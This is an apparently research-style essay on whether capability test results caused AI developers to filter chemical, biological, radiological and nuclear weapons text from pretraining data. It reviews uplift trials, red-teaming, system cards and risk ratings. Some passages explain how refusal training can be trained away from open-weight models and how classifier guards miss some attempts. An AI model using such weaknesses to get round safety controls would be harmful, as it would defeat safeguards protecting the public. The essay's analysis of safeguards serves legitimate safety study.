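# Did capability findings cause AI developers to filter weapons data from pretraining?

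## Data filters, capability tests and how one could cause the other

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents from the corpus, the very large body of text a language model learns from. AI developers have used it for years to remove duplicates and abusive text. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported using it on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The idea is that a model should have trouble providing dangerous information that was not in its training data.

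In the same year, both companies reported that they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice towards such a weapon. These findings may have led to the filtering, but the shared timing proves little, because developers filter data at the very start of a model's development and run most tests near the end.

### Where each safeguard acts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model predicts each next fragment of text in the corpus, and a training program adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also known as weights) to make later predictions slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch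 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training follows and needs less computing. Developers show the model sample answers, collect people's ratings of its outputs and reward the outputs that people prefer. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly affects how it uses that knowledge.

A pretraining data filter scores the documents in the corpus and removes those rated harmful before the first stage of training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter. A keyword list picks out documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) then scores only those documents, so filtering uses less than 1% of the computing for the whole training run. Downsampling is a cruder measure with a similar aim. The developer uses only a fraction of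 a dataset, such as half of a biology collection, without judging individual documents.

Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo this training, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining, though modest further training may restore it. A classifier guard is a separate model that screens users' inputs and the original model's outputs and blocks harmful exchanges, without changing the original model.

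A guard works only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run it without the guard and train away its refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, which accompanies the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, therefore treats refusals and input filters as plausible protection only behind an interface that the developer monitors. A data filter should survive open release better, since it leaves less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But data filters also have weaknesses, because much biology serves vaccine research as well as weapons, a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless texts, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that "developers currently rely more heavily on post-deployment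 mitigations". Data filtering was therefore not the industry's usual response to a bad test result, and a claim that it was the response in a particular case needs evidence from that case.

### What the tests measure

A capability finding is any test result, expert report or formal rating that indicates how far a model could help someone do serious harm. The easiest findings to obtain come from multiple-choice knowledge tests. A widely used one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers knowledge adjacent to weapons development and offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. A computer can mark it quickly, and developers can repeat it on every model. But a high score shows only that the model has knowledge a weapons-maker might also want, not that access to the model would help one.

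Expert red-teaming tests a model in more depth. Specialists question the model freely, follow up on its answers and try to get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from benchmark testing because the exchange is adversarial and changes as it proceeds. The results are largely expert judgement, and reports on different models are hard to compare.

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable", so such a trial needs a control group. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources,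 while others also had a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher. However, in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed and eight people are too few to settle much. A claim that worsening test results caused filtering therefore has to specify the test and the model.

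Developers connect findings to decisions through capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in the company's policy, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both use such thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a CBRN weapon.

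The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a policy under which a developer must add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring once a model reaches a capability threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, name the same three measures when they describe how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded to their own biological tests in 2025. Neither list includes filtering or any other change to the pretraining data.

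### Why most findings come too late for the model tested

A dangerous-capability test needs a reasonably finished model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and the Forum had earlier placed many biosafety tests after post-training but before safeguards are added. By then the model has already learned from its corpus, so a finding about it can change only a later model's corpus, unless the developer scraps the pretraining run and pays for another. Testing takes days or perhaps a couple of weeks, and a company that gets a bad result can add refusal training, add safeguards around the model or delay the release, all of which are cheaper than repeating pretraining.

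A model's release can come long after its pretraining data ends. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the company's open-weight models, is dated 5 August 2025. OpenAI gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2024, fourteen months earlier. A finding from spring 2025 precedes the release of gpt-oss but may still have come too late to affect what the models learned, so a release date can be misleading about the order of events. The knowledge cutoff cannot settle that order either, because it does not show when OpenAI ran the filter or began pretraining.

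The useful date would be when the company finalized its pretraining corpus, but companies seldom publish it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposed that, before a major training run, developers disclose its expected start and end dates, a description of the dataset and the capability level they expect. If OpenAI and Anthropic had done this, readers could look up the order of events.

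Forecasting loosens the constraint somewhat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a team expecting a planned model to go well beyond the current frontier may study the threats beforehand and recommend "pre-emptive strategies like modifying training data". A developer might then extrapolate from rising scores and filter the data before any model has crossed a threshold. In that case, capability findings would have caused the filter even though no single result was alarming.

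A newer training method could loosen it further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters during training and remove that part before release. A company could then test the model first and remove the knowledge afterwards, without changing the corpus.

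### Four roles a test can play

A test is a trigger when its result leads the developer to filter, meaning that with a different result the company would not have filtered, or would have filtered later or less strictly. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, its package of stronger deployment and security safeguards, is a documented case of test results triggering a different decision. Anthropic says it activated ASL-3 because improving test performance left it unable to rule out uplift with confidence. The stated effect was to add protections around the model, not to filter its training data.

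Findings can also add to general background concern. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with warnings from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI about their latest models, then turn to their main concern, that anyone can tamper with an open-weight model. The OpenAI warning dates from July 2025 and the paper from August. Planning, pretraining and testing a suite of models takes longer than a few weeks, so that warning at least is very unlikely to have prompted the work, though it helped to explain why the work mattered.

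Developers sometimes use a capability test to evaluate filters while building them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used WMDP questions to compare Anthropic's candidate filters and choose a cut-off. WMDP would have served this purpose even if no model had ever produced a worrying score.

Finally, a developer can test a model after filtering its data, as a check. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the finished gpt-oss, whose pretraining data it had already filtered, towards harmful capabilities to see how dangerous it could become. The results cannot have caused that filter, but they could still act as a trigger by influencing the next model's corpus.

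### What evidence would separate them

Dates are the obvious place to begin, and an invented case shows how far they go. Suppose an imaginary developer has the following year.

| Month | Event | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Engineers extend a filter for pornography to cover weapons text, because the company's lawyers want it | No |
| February | Pretraining of Model 2 begins on the filtered corpus | No |
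| April | Outside experts report that the older Model 1 gives novices worrying help | Yes |
| September | The company releases Model 2 and mentions the filter | Yes |

Dates can refute a causal claim but cannot establish one. The filter was three months older than the experts' report, so the report could not have led to it, although an outsider who saw only the April and September dates would conclude that it did. If the report had instead dated from the previous December, it would have preceded the filter but still not caused it, because the engineers were responding to the lawyers and would have built the filter anyway.

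The developer's stated reason can be stronger evidence of a causal link if it is specific. Chen and colleagues cite the commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to limit the spread of harmful information, which is a real reason but isn't tied to a particular result. A commitment, written before the finding, to filter the pretraining data if a test gave a specified result would be much stronger evidence. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety policies, classifies such promises as "consequence linkage", which covers "what action a specified result obligates". Explanations that a company offers afterwards deserve some caution, because it has an interest in looking responsive to risk. A company's silence is also weak evidence, because it may have security reasons for not describing what it removed.

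If capability findings cause developers to filter, more worrying findings should also lead to stricter filters, with a lower cut-off for removal, more topics covered and more documents removed. If a developer kept the same filter across several models while their capability ratings rose, that would be evidence against the findings having caused the filtering. This comparison would probably be the most informative, but it is also the hardest to make because developers publish so little about their training data.

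Cases where a developer got an alarming test result or filtered its data, but not both, are also useful. A developer that filtered while its tests were still reassuring didn't need an alarming result to act, though it may have acted on a forecast. If a developer got an alarming result and responded with safeguards and security instead of filtering, then such results don't always lead to filtering.

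The most ordinary rival cause is content moderation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work that used data selection to reduce toxicity, and OpenAI reports using its moderation tools and safety classifiers to help keep harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of GPT-5's training data. A company that already has such filters could add weapons text as another category without being prompted by a test result. Regulation may also encourage filtering. The European Union's 2025 code of practice covers risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced models, which gives a developer a reason to filter regardless of what its own tests show.

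Open release is a third possible cause, and it at least allows a comparison, because the same company may also train closed models. OpenAI first built the filter it used for gpt-oss for GPT-4o, whose weights it did not release. The prospect of open release may explain why OpenAI reused the filter in 2025, but it does not explain well why OpenAI built it.

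## 2023 to August 2024: early biological tests and the GPT-4o filter

In August 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered CBRN text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. By then it had twice studied how much its earlier model, GPT-4, could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic had published a similar study of its own models. Some of this work came early enough to influence GPT-4o's pretraining data, but neither company described data filtering as a response to these studies.

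### GPT-4's weapons tests and its data filter

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model's release in March 2023, more than 50 experts took part, including specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. Some tested whether the model could supply information needed to develop or acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons.

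The testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts can understand. However, many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers contained more errors. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to obtain a weapon.

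This counts as a capability finding, but a rough one. OpenAI does not report the number of questions or the average time saved, so it is hard to tell how much a typical user would have gained.

The experts started work after training had ended, so their findings could not have changed GPT-4's own corpus. OpenAI did filter that corpus for inappropriate erotic text, using its own classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents that probably contained it. It also removed personal information where it could. In a summary, OpenAI refers to removing "certain kinds of content that violate our usage policies" and gives erotic content as the example, so it may have filtered other categories it did not name. But it does not mention removing weapons text. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a university research centre's assessment of the company's openness about GPT-4, likewise quotes only the passage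 on erotic text to describe how harmful data was filtered.

OpenAI responded to the experts' findings in other ways, by retraining the finished model to refuse harmful requests and improving the systems it uses to detect misuse.

### Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes a six-month project in which the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its model. The experts used a special interface without the public version's monitoring. The model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most of the areas they studied, but not all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone and do some things they otherwise could not. It thought these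 effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, and warned that serious risks could arrive within two to three years.

Anthropic also reported that "straightforward changes in the training process" had meaningfully reduced harmful outputs. These changes helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and were not an early version of the data filtering Anthropic tested two years later. Anthropic's example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the results. Like refusal training, this method leaves the model's knowledge of biology in place.

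Anthropic also deployed classifier guards, which it called "classifier-based filters". It had drawn up a longer, unpublished list of mitigations covering every step of development and deployment, which may have included data filtering.

In one of its warnings, Anthropic said it suspected that people could extract dangerous biological abilities from openly available models by changing their parameters, unless developers found new kinds of mitigation. This is an argument for filtering, because refusals and guards offer little protection against such changes, but Anthropic did not propose removing the data.

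### The January 2024 uplift trial

GPT-4's red-teamers had compared the model with search engines but had not run a controlled trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes such a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

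Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks so that the answers together would not form a plan for any one weapon. Its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Average gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
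|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version, no refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. It tested each measure, task and group separately, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction it used divides the usual cut-off for significance by the number of tests. The trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups, so correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the cut-off from 5% to 0.1%. Only a very large effect could meet that cut-off with about 25 people in each arm. OpenAI adds in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

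The trial is weak evidence of uplift, and it certainly does not show that there was none. With GPT-4, more people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, OpenAI's chosen threshold for greater concern, on almost every task, though again the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI pointed out that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may be much more harmful. Its main conclusion was that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cautioned that this conclusion may overstate the results, and made the same criticism of a reassuring report from the think tank RAND.

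The large time savings from the earlier red-teaming did not reappear, but the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average, so no one could have saved hours on any of them.

OpenAI also found, incidentally, that more dangerous material was online than it had expected, including step-by-step methods that anyone could find with a quick search. A corpus collected from the web would probably contain some of this material, which is a reason to filter. But filtering achieves less if a malicious person can find the same pages without a model. OpenAI did not discuss either implication. It intended the trial as a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing.

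### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, describes the CBRN filter in one sentence. The company used its Moderation API and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to "harmful content or information hazards", such as child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. The Moderation API is a service that lets outside developers screen text for harmful content. An information hazard is information that could help someone do harm, even if it is true and neutrally worded.

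OpenAI called filtering an additional layer of defence. It wrote that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". A filter keeps or removes a document regardless of who might later ask about its contents. If a worrying test result had led OpenAI to add the CBRN category, one might expect the company to say so here, or at least to do more than list the category.

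OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats, the lowest of four risk levels it had introduced in December 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). For CBRN, Low meant that a model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Medium meant that it gave existing experts meaningfully better help towards a known threat. High meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In OpenAI's tests, experts and novices answered questions with the help of the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o without refusals. OpenAI also ran automated tests, including one on practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, in which the model scored 69% when OpenAI took its most common answer from ten attempts.

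OpenAI describes this Low rating as "before mitigations", but the training data had already been filtered before anyone could test the model. The filter may have helped keep the rating Low, or GPT-4o might have been rated Low without it. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data, so the rating does not show whether the filter worked. The card also gives detailed results only for biology, although the filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear material too.

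### Which findings came early enough

GPT-4o's pretraining data runs to October 2023, so OpenAI cannot have finished filtering it before then. OpenAI had early versions of the model ready for outside testers by the beginning of March 2024. It therefore probably finished filtering the main corpus between those dates, though it could have built the filter earlier.

| Date | Event | Could it have prompted the GPT-4o filter? |
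|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Experts test GPT-4 on CBRN weapons | Yes |
| July 2023 | Anthropic publishes its biological findings | Yes |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its risk levels | Possibly, if the corpus was not final |
| January 2024 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 uplift trial | Possibly, especially if OpenAI acted on early results |
| March to June 2024 | Outside experts test GPT-4o | Almost certainly not |
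| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's Low rating | No |

A threshold finding about GPT-4o cannot have triggered its filter, because OpenAI rated the model after pretraining and gave it a biological rating below Medium. OpenAI's Medium ratings for later models, which began in September 2024, also came too late to have triggered it.

It is harder to rule out that a forecast led OpenAI to filter GPT-4o's data. The Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to testing before, during and after training, and to forecasting risks early enough to prepare safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes the framework while this first version was still in force, lists "data redaction" as a mitigation, along with refusals and usage monitoring. So OpenAI probably considered removing data an option. But it has not published a forecast that led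 it to filter GPT-4o's data, and a Low rating would not have required filtering.

Of the capability findings, those from GPT-4's red-teaming are the most plausible trigger for the GPT-4o filter. The red-teaming ended about seven months before GPT-4o's training data cutoff and covered the same four kinds of weapon as the filter. The timing also fits because OpenAI did not mention weapons when it described the GPT-4 filter, but did when it described the GPT-4o filter.

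A safety statement that OpenAI (2023) published on 26 October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit weakens the case that GPT-4's red-teaming led to the weapons filter. OpenAI described the weapons red-teaming at some length, including the hours that testers had saved. In a separate passage on data controls, it listed material it removed, such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information. It did not mention CBRN there or connect the red-teaming with its data filters. These were only examples, so OpenAI may already have had a weapons filter and left it out. But the summit was about dangers of this kind, so a weapons filter would have been an obvious example to include. The omission makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI added the category later, at least seven months after GPT-4's red-teaming ended.

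The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, one day after OpenAI's statement, suggested that developers could use data controls and audits to find and remove training data likely to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. A CBRN filter closely matches that description. OpenAI had already used the heading "Data Input Controls and Audit" in its own statement, so it knew that the government was interested in the subject. OpenAI has not said whether the suggestion had any effect.

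### The content-moderation explanation

OpenAI may have extended a system that it already used for other harmful text. The tools are good evidence for this, because the company built its moderation classifiers to detect content that breaks its rules. OpenAI also reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 could help write clear definitions of prohibited content and label examples for training a classifier, which let the company build classifiers "for new content areas faster than before". Adding a weapons category would have taken fairly little work by then.

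The other categories in the list also support this explanation. OpenAI did not need a capability threshold to exclude hateful content or child sexual abuse material from its training data. A company can exclude such material because it is illegal, offensive or embarrassing when a model repeats it, and may treat weapons instructions in much the same way.

But weapons text can be harder to recognise from its language than the abusive messages a moderation system usually handles, because a dangerous laboratory protocol may look like any other scientific document. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that such text was harmful because of what a model could learn from it. The phrase "information hazards" suggests that the company was thinking this way, and GPT-4's red-teaming had given it a reason to. The testers had found that the danger lay largely in making obscure public information easy to obtain,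 and removing some of that information from the corpus would be a sensible response.

The two explanations are compatible. Content moderation explains well how OpenAI filtered the data, and GPT-4's red-teaming may help explain why CBRN joined the list. On the published evidence, the red-teaming is better described as part of the background concern than as a trigger. OpenAI has never stated that the GPT-4 results led it to remove weapons text from the corpus, or that it would have kept the text if the results had been reassuring.

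### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has never said when it first built the CBRN filter. One of the models it released between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have been the first to use it. Internal records dating the filter to before August 2022 would rule out the GPT-4 red-teaming as the cause, while a date in late 2023 would leave the red-teaming, the summit and the new Preparedness Framework as possible causes. In a general safety update, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in "pre-training data safety" but did not explain what this involved.

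OpenAI has also never disclosed how much text the filter removed, either in documents or as a share of the corpus. It has not published the score at which the filter rejected a document, its definition of CBRN material, or the proportion of harmless biology and chemistry text removed by mistake. It is also unclear whether the Moderation API or the separate safety classifiers handled the weapons category. The filter could have removed a few explicit weapons manuals or much of the research literature on dangerous pathogens, which would affect a model's knowledge very differently. The missing figures also matter for gpt-oss, because OpenAI reused the filter for it.

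## September 2024 to July 2025: OpenAI's risk ratings rise and filtering is listed as a response

When OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's weapons filter, it rated the model Low for biological threats. In September 2024 it gave its first Medium rating for CBRN to o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. By July 2025 it was treating a new product as High. During this period OpenAI also began to list filtering CBRN text among its responses to rising capabilities. This is the best published evidence that test results caused the company to filter, but it is weakened by the fact that OpenAI was already filtering before it gave the higher ratings.

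| Date | Model | Rating | How OpenAI described the filtering of weapons text |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | Medium | Removal of "sensitive CBRN content", as one of its "broader pre-training mitigations" |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Removal of content that could enable CBRN proliferation, under measures "introduced in o-series" |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, close to High | The same measure, first in a single list of mitigations |
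| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Medium | Removal of a "highly targeted" set of data with little or no legitimate use |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High | The same measure as for o3-mini, under "other mitigations in place" |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | No mention |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | High, as a precaution | No mention of weapons in the general passage on training data |

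From April 2025, the ratings cover only biological and chemical weapons, because nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the three categories that OpenAI rates under its revised Preparedness Framework.

### The results behind the Medium ratings

OpenAI published the system card for the full o1 model on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). It found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met the threshold for Medium risk. It did not think o1 would enable non-experts to reproduce one, since they would also need hands-on laboratory skills.

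In one test, 46 biology experts compared o1's answers with some of the best answers human experts had written using the internet. A version of o1 without safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. Six other biologists used o1 for a week, and the main benefit, as with GPT-4, was speed. All six said it sped up their searches, but only two said it was significantly helpful in providing information they would not have found online.

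The model did less well on practical problems. It scored 59% on multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, 18 points more than GPT-4o. But when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol, it scored below the median scientist with a doctorate, who got 42%.

Findings about nuclear and radiological weapons contributed little to the rating. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with o1 about these weapons and, after review, rated 32 Low and 10 Medium. OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop them. The filter still covered all four kinds of weapon, which is easier to explain if OpenAI was excluding a general category of harmful text than if it was responding to particular test results.

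The results for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI (2025) released on 31 January, were broadly similar. It scored lower than o1 on the virology questions, at 53%, but matched the expert average of 38.4% on another test of laboratory protocols. OpenAI had written in December that non-experts needed laboratory skills that the models "cannot replace", but in January it changed this to "cannot yet replace".

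### How the filter became a Preparedness mitigation

In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards "in response to increasing capabilities". It had concentrated on CBRN and persuasion because its risk ratings for both had recently risen to Medium. Its list of measures begins with "broader pre-training mitigations", such as removing sensitive CBRN content.

This is the earliest clear case of OpenAI presenting the filter as a Preparedness mitigation, a safeguard against the dangers that its framework tracks. OpenAI had published a separate card for o1-preview in September. If that card has a similar entry, the date would move back by three months, but the argument would not change much because GPT-4o's filter came even earlier.

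In August, OpenAI mentioned CBRN in its general description of how it cleaned GPT-4o's training data. In the equivalent passage for o1, it named only explicit material such as child sexual abuse material, and listed CBRN under the Preparedness mitigations instead. The new Medium rating may well explain this move, but OpenAI could have listed the filter under a different heading without changing what the filter removes.

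The word "broader" is the best evidence that OpenAI widened the filter after the Medium rating, but it may only mean that these were general measures. OpenAI would have had very little time to widen the filter for o1 itself in response to the rating. Outside testers had versions of o1 from October 2024, so OpenAI would have had to change the filter and finish pretraining within a few weeks of rating o1-preview.

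OpenAI also tests models during development, so it may have known about the rising scores before September. But it attributes the o-series' gains to reasoning, which it teaches after pretraining, so it could not have measured those gains in time to change the same model's pretraining data.

For o3-mini, OpenAI listed older mitigations separately from new ones. It put CBRN filtering with the older ones, under "Mitigations introduced in o-series". The new ones were monitoring for cyberattacks, better moderation classifiers, investigations of political influence operations, and planning for models that might copy or improve themselves. So by January 2025 OpenAI did not regard the filter as a new response to o3-mini's results.

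The heading "introduced in o-series" is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o card. GPT-4o does not belong to the o-series, and OpenAI disclosed its CBRN filter a month before releasing the first o-series model. Either OpenAI used the heading loosely or it introduced a second version of the filter with the o-series, though it has never described one.

### The "in response" passage

Deep research is a tool that searches the web and writes reports, using an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contains a more serious warning than any the company had given before. Several of OpenAI's biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would be enough for a High rating. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". The card does not name the tests that led OpenAI to this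 view, and it omits the earlier reassurance about non-experts.

OpenAI then cited the capability gains of its reasoning models and wrote that, "in response to these increases" and given Medium ratings in all four risk areas, it had strengthened its safeguards. The first safeguard it listed was filtering harmful training data, including content that could enable CBRN proliferation. Read alone, this looks like a plain statement that the capability gains and risk ratings led to the filtering.

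The o3-mini card, published 25 days earlier, makes that reading much less convincing. It introduced OpenAI's mitigations with almost the same sentence and listed the same eight measures in slightly different words, but it put older and new measures under separate headings. The deep research card combined them into one list. The filter probably comes first only because that list roughly follows the order of development, with pretraining before post-training and monitoring.

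The list includes both older and newer measures, so a measure's inclusion is little evidence of when OpenAI introduced it. Deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to consider written safety rules before it answers, was new with the o-series. But the entry on pretraining also mentions a filter for personal information, which OpenAI had been removing from training data since GPT-4.

A pretraining filter would also be an odd response to deep research. OpenAI describes training the tool on browsing tasks and reusing safety data from o1, and does not mention any new pretraining. The tool can also read web pages while it works, so it may find material that a filter had removed from the corpus. OpenAI warned at length about a similar problem in its evaluations, where the model could look up the answers and make its scores misleading.

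The passage is still some evidence that capability findings influenced filtering. OpenAI said that rising capabilities had led it to strengthen its safeguards as a group, and it listed filtering among them. The test results probably gave OpenAI another reason to keep filtering, and may have led it to widen the filter for a later model. For instance, it could have changed o3's pretraining data after the first Medium rating, but it has not said when it pretrained o3.

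The results did not lead OpenAI to start filtering, however, because it had already filtered data for GPT-4o. The results may have led OpenAI to make the filter stricter, but it has published nothing that would allow a comparison of the filter before and after.

### GPT-4.5's narrower wording

OpenAI (2025) published the GPT-4.5 card two days after the deep research card. GPT-4.5 is useful evidence because its improvements came largely from more pretraining rather than reasoning. It was OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and OpenAI had to decide what to include in its pretraining corpus. OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN, although it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests.

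OpenAI reported removing "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data", chosen because it had little or no legitimate use. OpenAI did not say that it removed the data in response to rising capabilities.

Taken literally, this rule differs from the one in the earlier cards. Content that "could enable CBRN proliferation" might include much ordinary research on dangerous pathogens. A rule that removes only text with little or no legitimate use would leave most of that research in the corpus, even where it could help someone build a weapon.

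If OpenAI did change the rule, it narrowed the filter just as its warnings became more serious. We would expect the opposite if worrying results led to stricter filtering. OpenAI might have had a good reason, such as finding that a wider filter damaged the model's knowledge of biology, but it has not reported one.

More likely, OpenAI was describing much the same filter more fully. It did not announce a change, and in April it went back to the earlier wording for o3 and o4-mini. In August it said that gpt-oss reused the filter from GPT-4o, which suggests that it had not replaced that filter with a very different one. But this is an inference from a few short phrases, so it is not conclusive.

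Many of OpenAI's biology tests measure whether a model can fix faulty laboratory work, a skill scientists need for legitimate reasons. A filter that removed only text without a legitimate use would probably leave most of the relevant knowledge in place, and so do little to lower the scores that had worried OpenAI.

### A new monitor for o3 and the June warning

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and rated both below High. In the models' system card, OpenAI repeated its warning that models were on the cusp of helping novices. With web access and without safety training, o3 scored 43% on the open-ended questions about faulty protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) later reported a lower score for o3, after OpenAI had done more to stop the model from finding answers online.

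OpenAI's new response to biological risk was a classifier guard, a reasoning model that it had deployed to check conversations about biological and chemical threats and block answers where needed. In a test on 309 unsafe conversations, which experts had produced in about a thousand hours of red-teaming, the guard missed four. The test did not account for attackers who try again after being blocked, so OpenAI relied on human monitoring to catch them. It listed CBRN data filtering separately, under "other mitigations in place".

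On 18 June the company said publicly that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets out its preparations:

- training models to refuse harmful requests and to withhold detailed instructions on sensitive biology
- monitors that can block unsafe answers
- human review and the suspension of accounts
- red-teaming of all the defences together
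- security controls to prevent the theft of model weights

Data filtering is not among them. OpenAI's comments to the press also focused on detection. Detection needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), with people ready to catch whatever the automated systems missed.

OpenAI more likely omitted filtering because it did not see it as a main part of its preparations for High than because it wanted to keep it secret. The company said it was withholding details that could help attackers, but a general statement that it filtered training data would hardly have helped them, and it had already published several. The omission does not mean that OpenAI had stopped filtering. It had listed CBRN filtering for o3 only two months before, and it wrote that an early version of the same plan already protected that model.

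The framework did not require filtering. OpenAI said a High rating for biology would require safeguards sufficient to stop users from gaining expert capabilities, but the company could choose how to achieve that.

### What the High designation activated

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, combines deep research with a tool that can operate a web browser. OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought this one might have crossed it through a series of small improvements.

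The improvement was uneven. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from finding and combining sources, which filtering pretraining data would do little to prevent.

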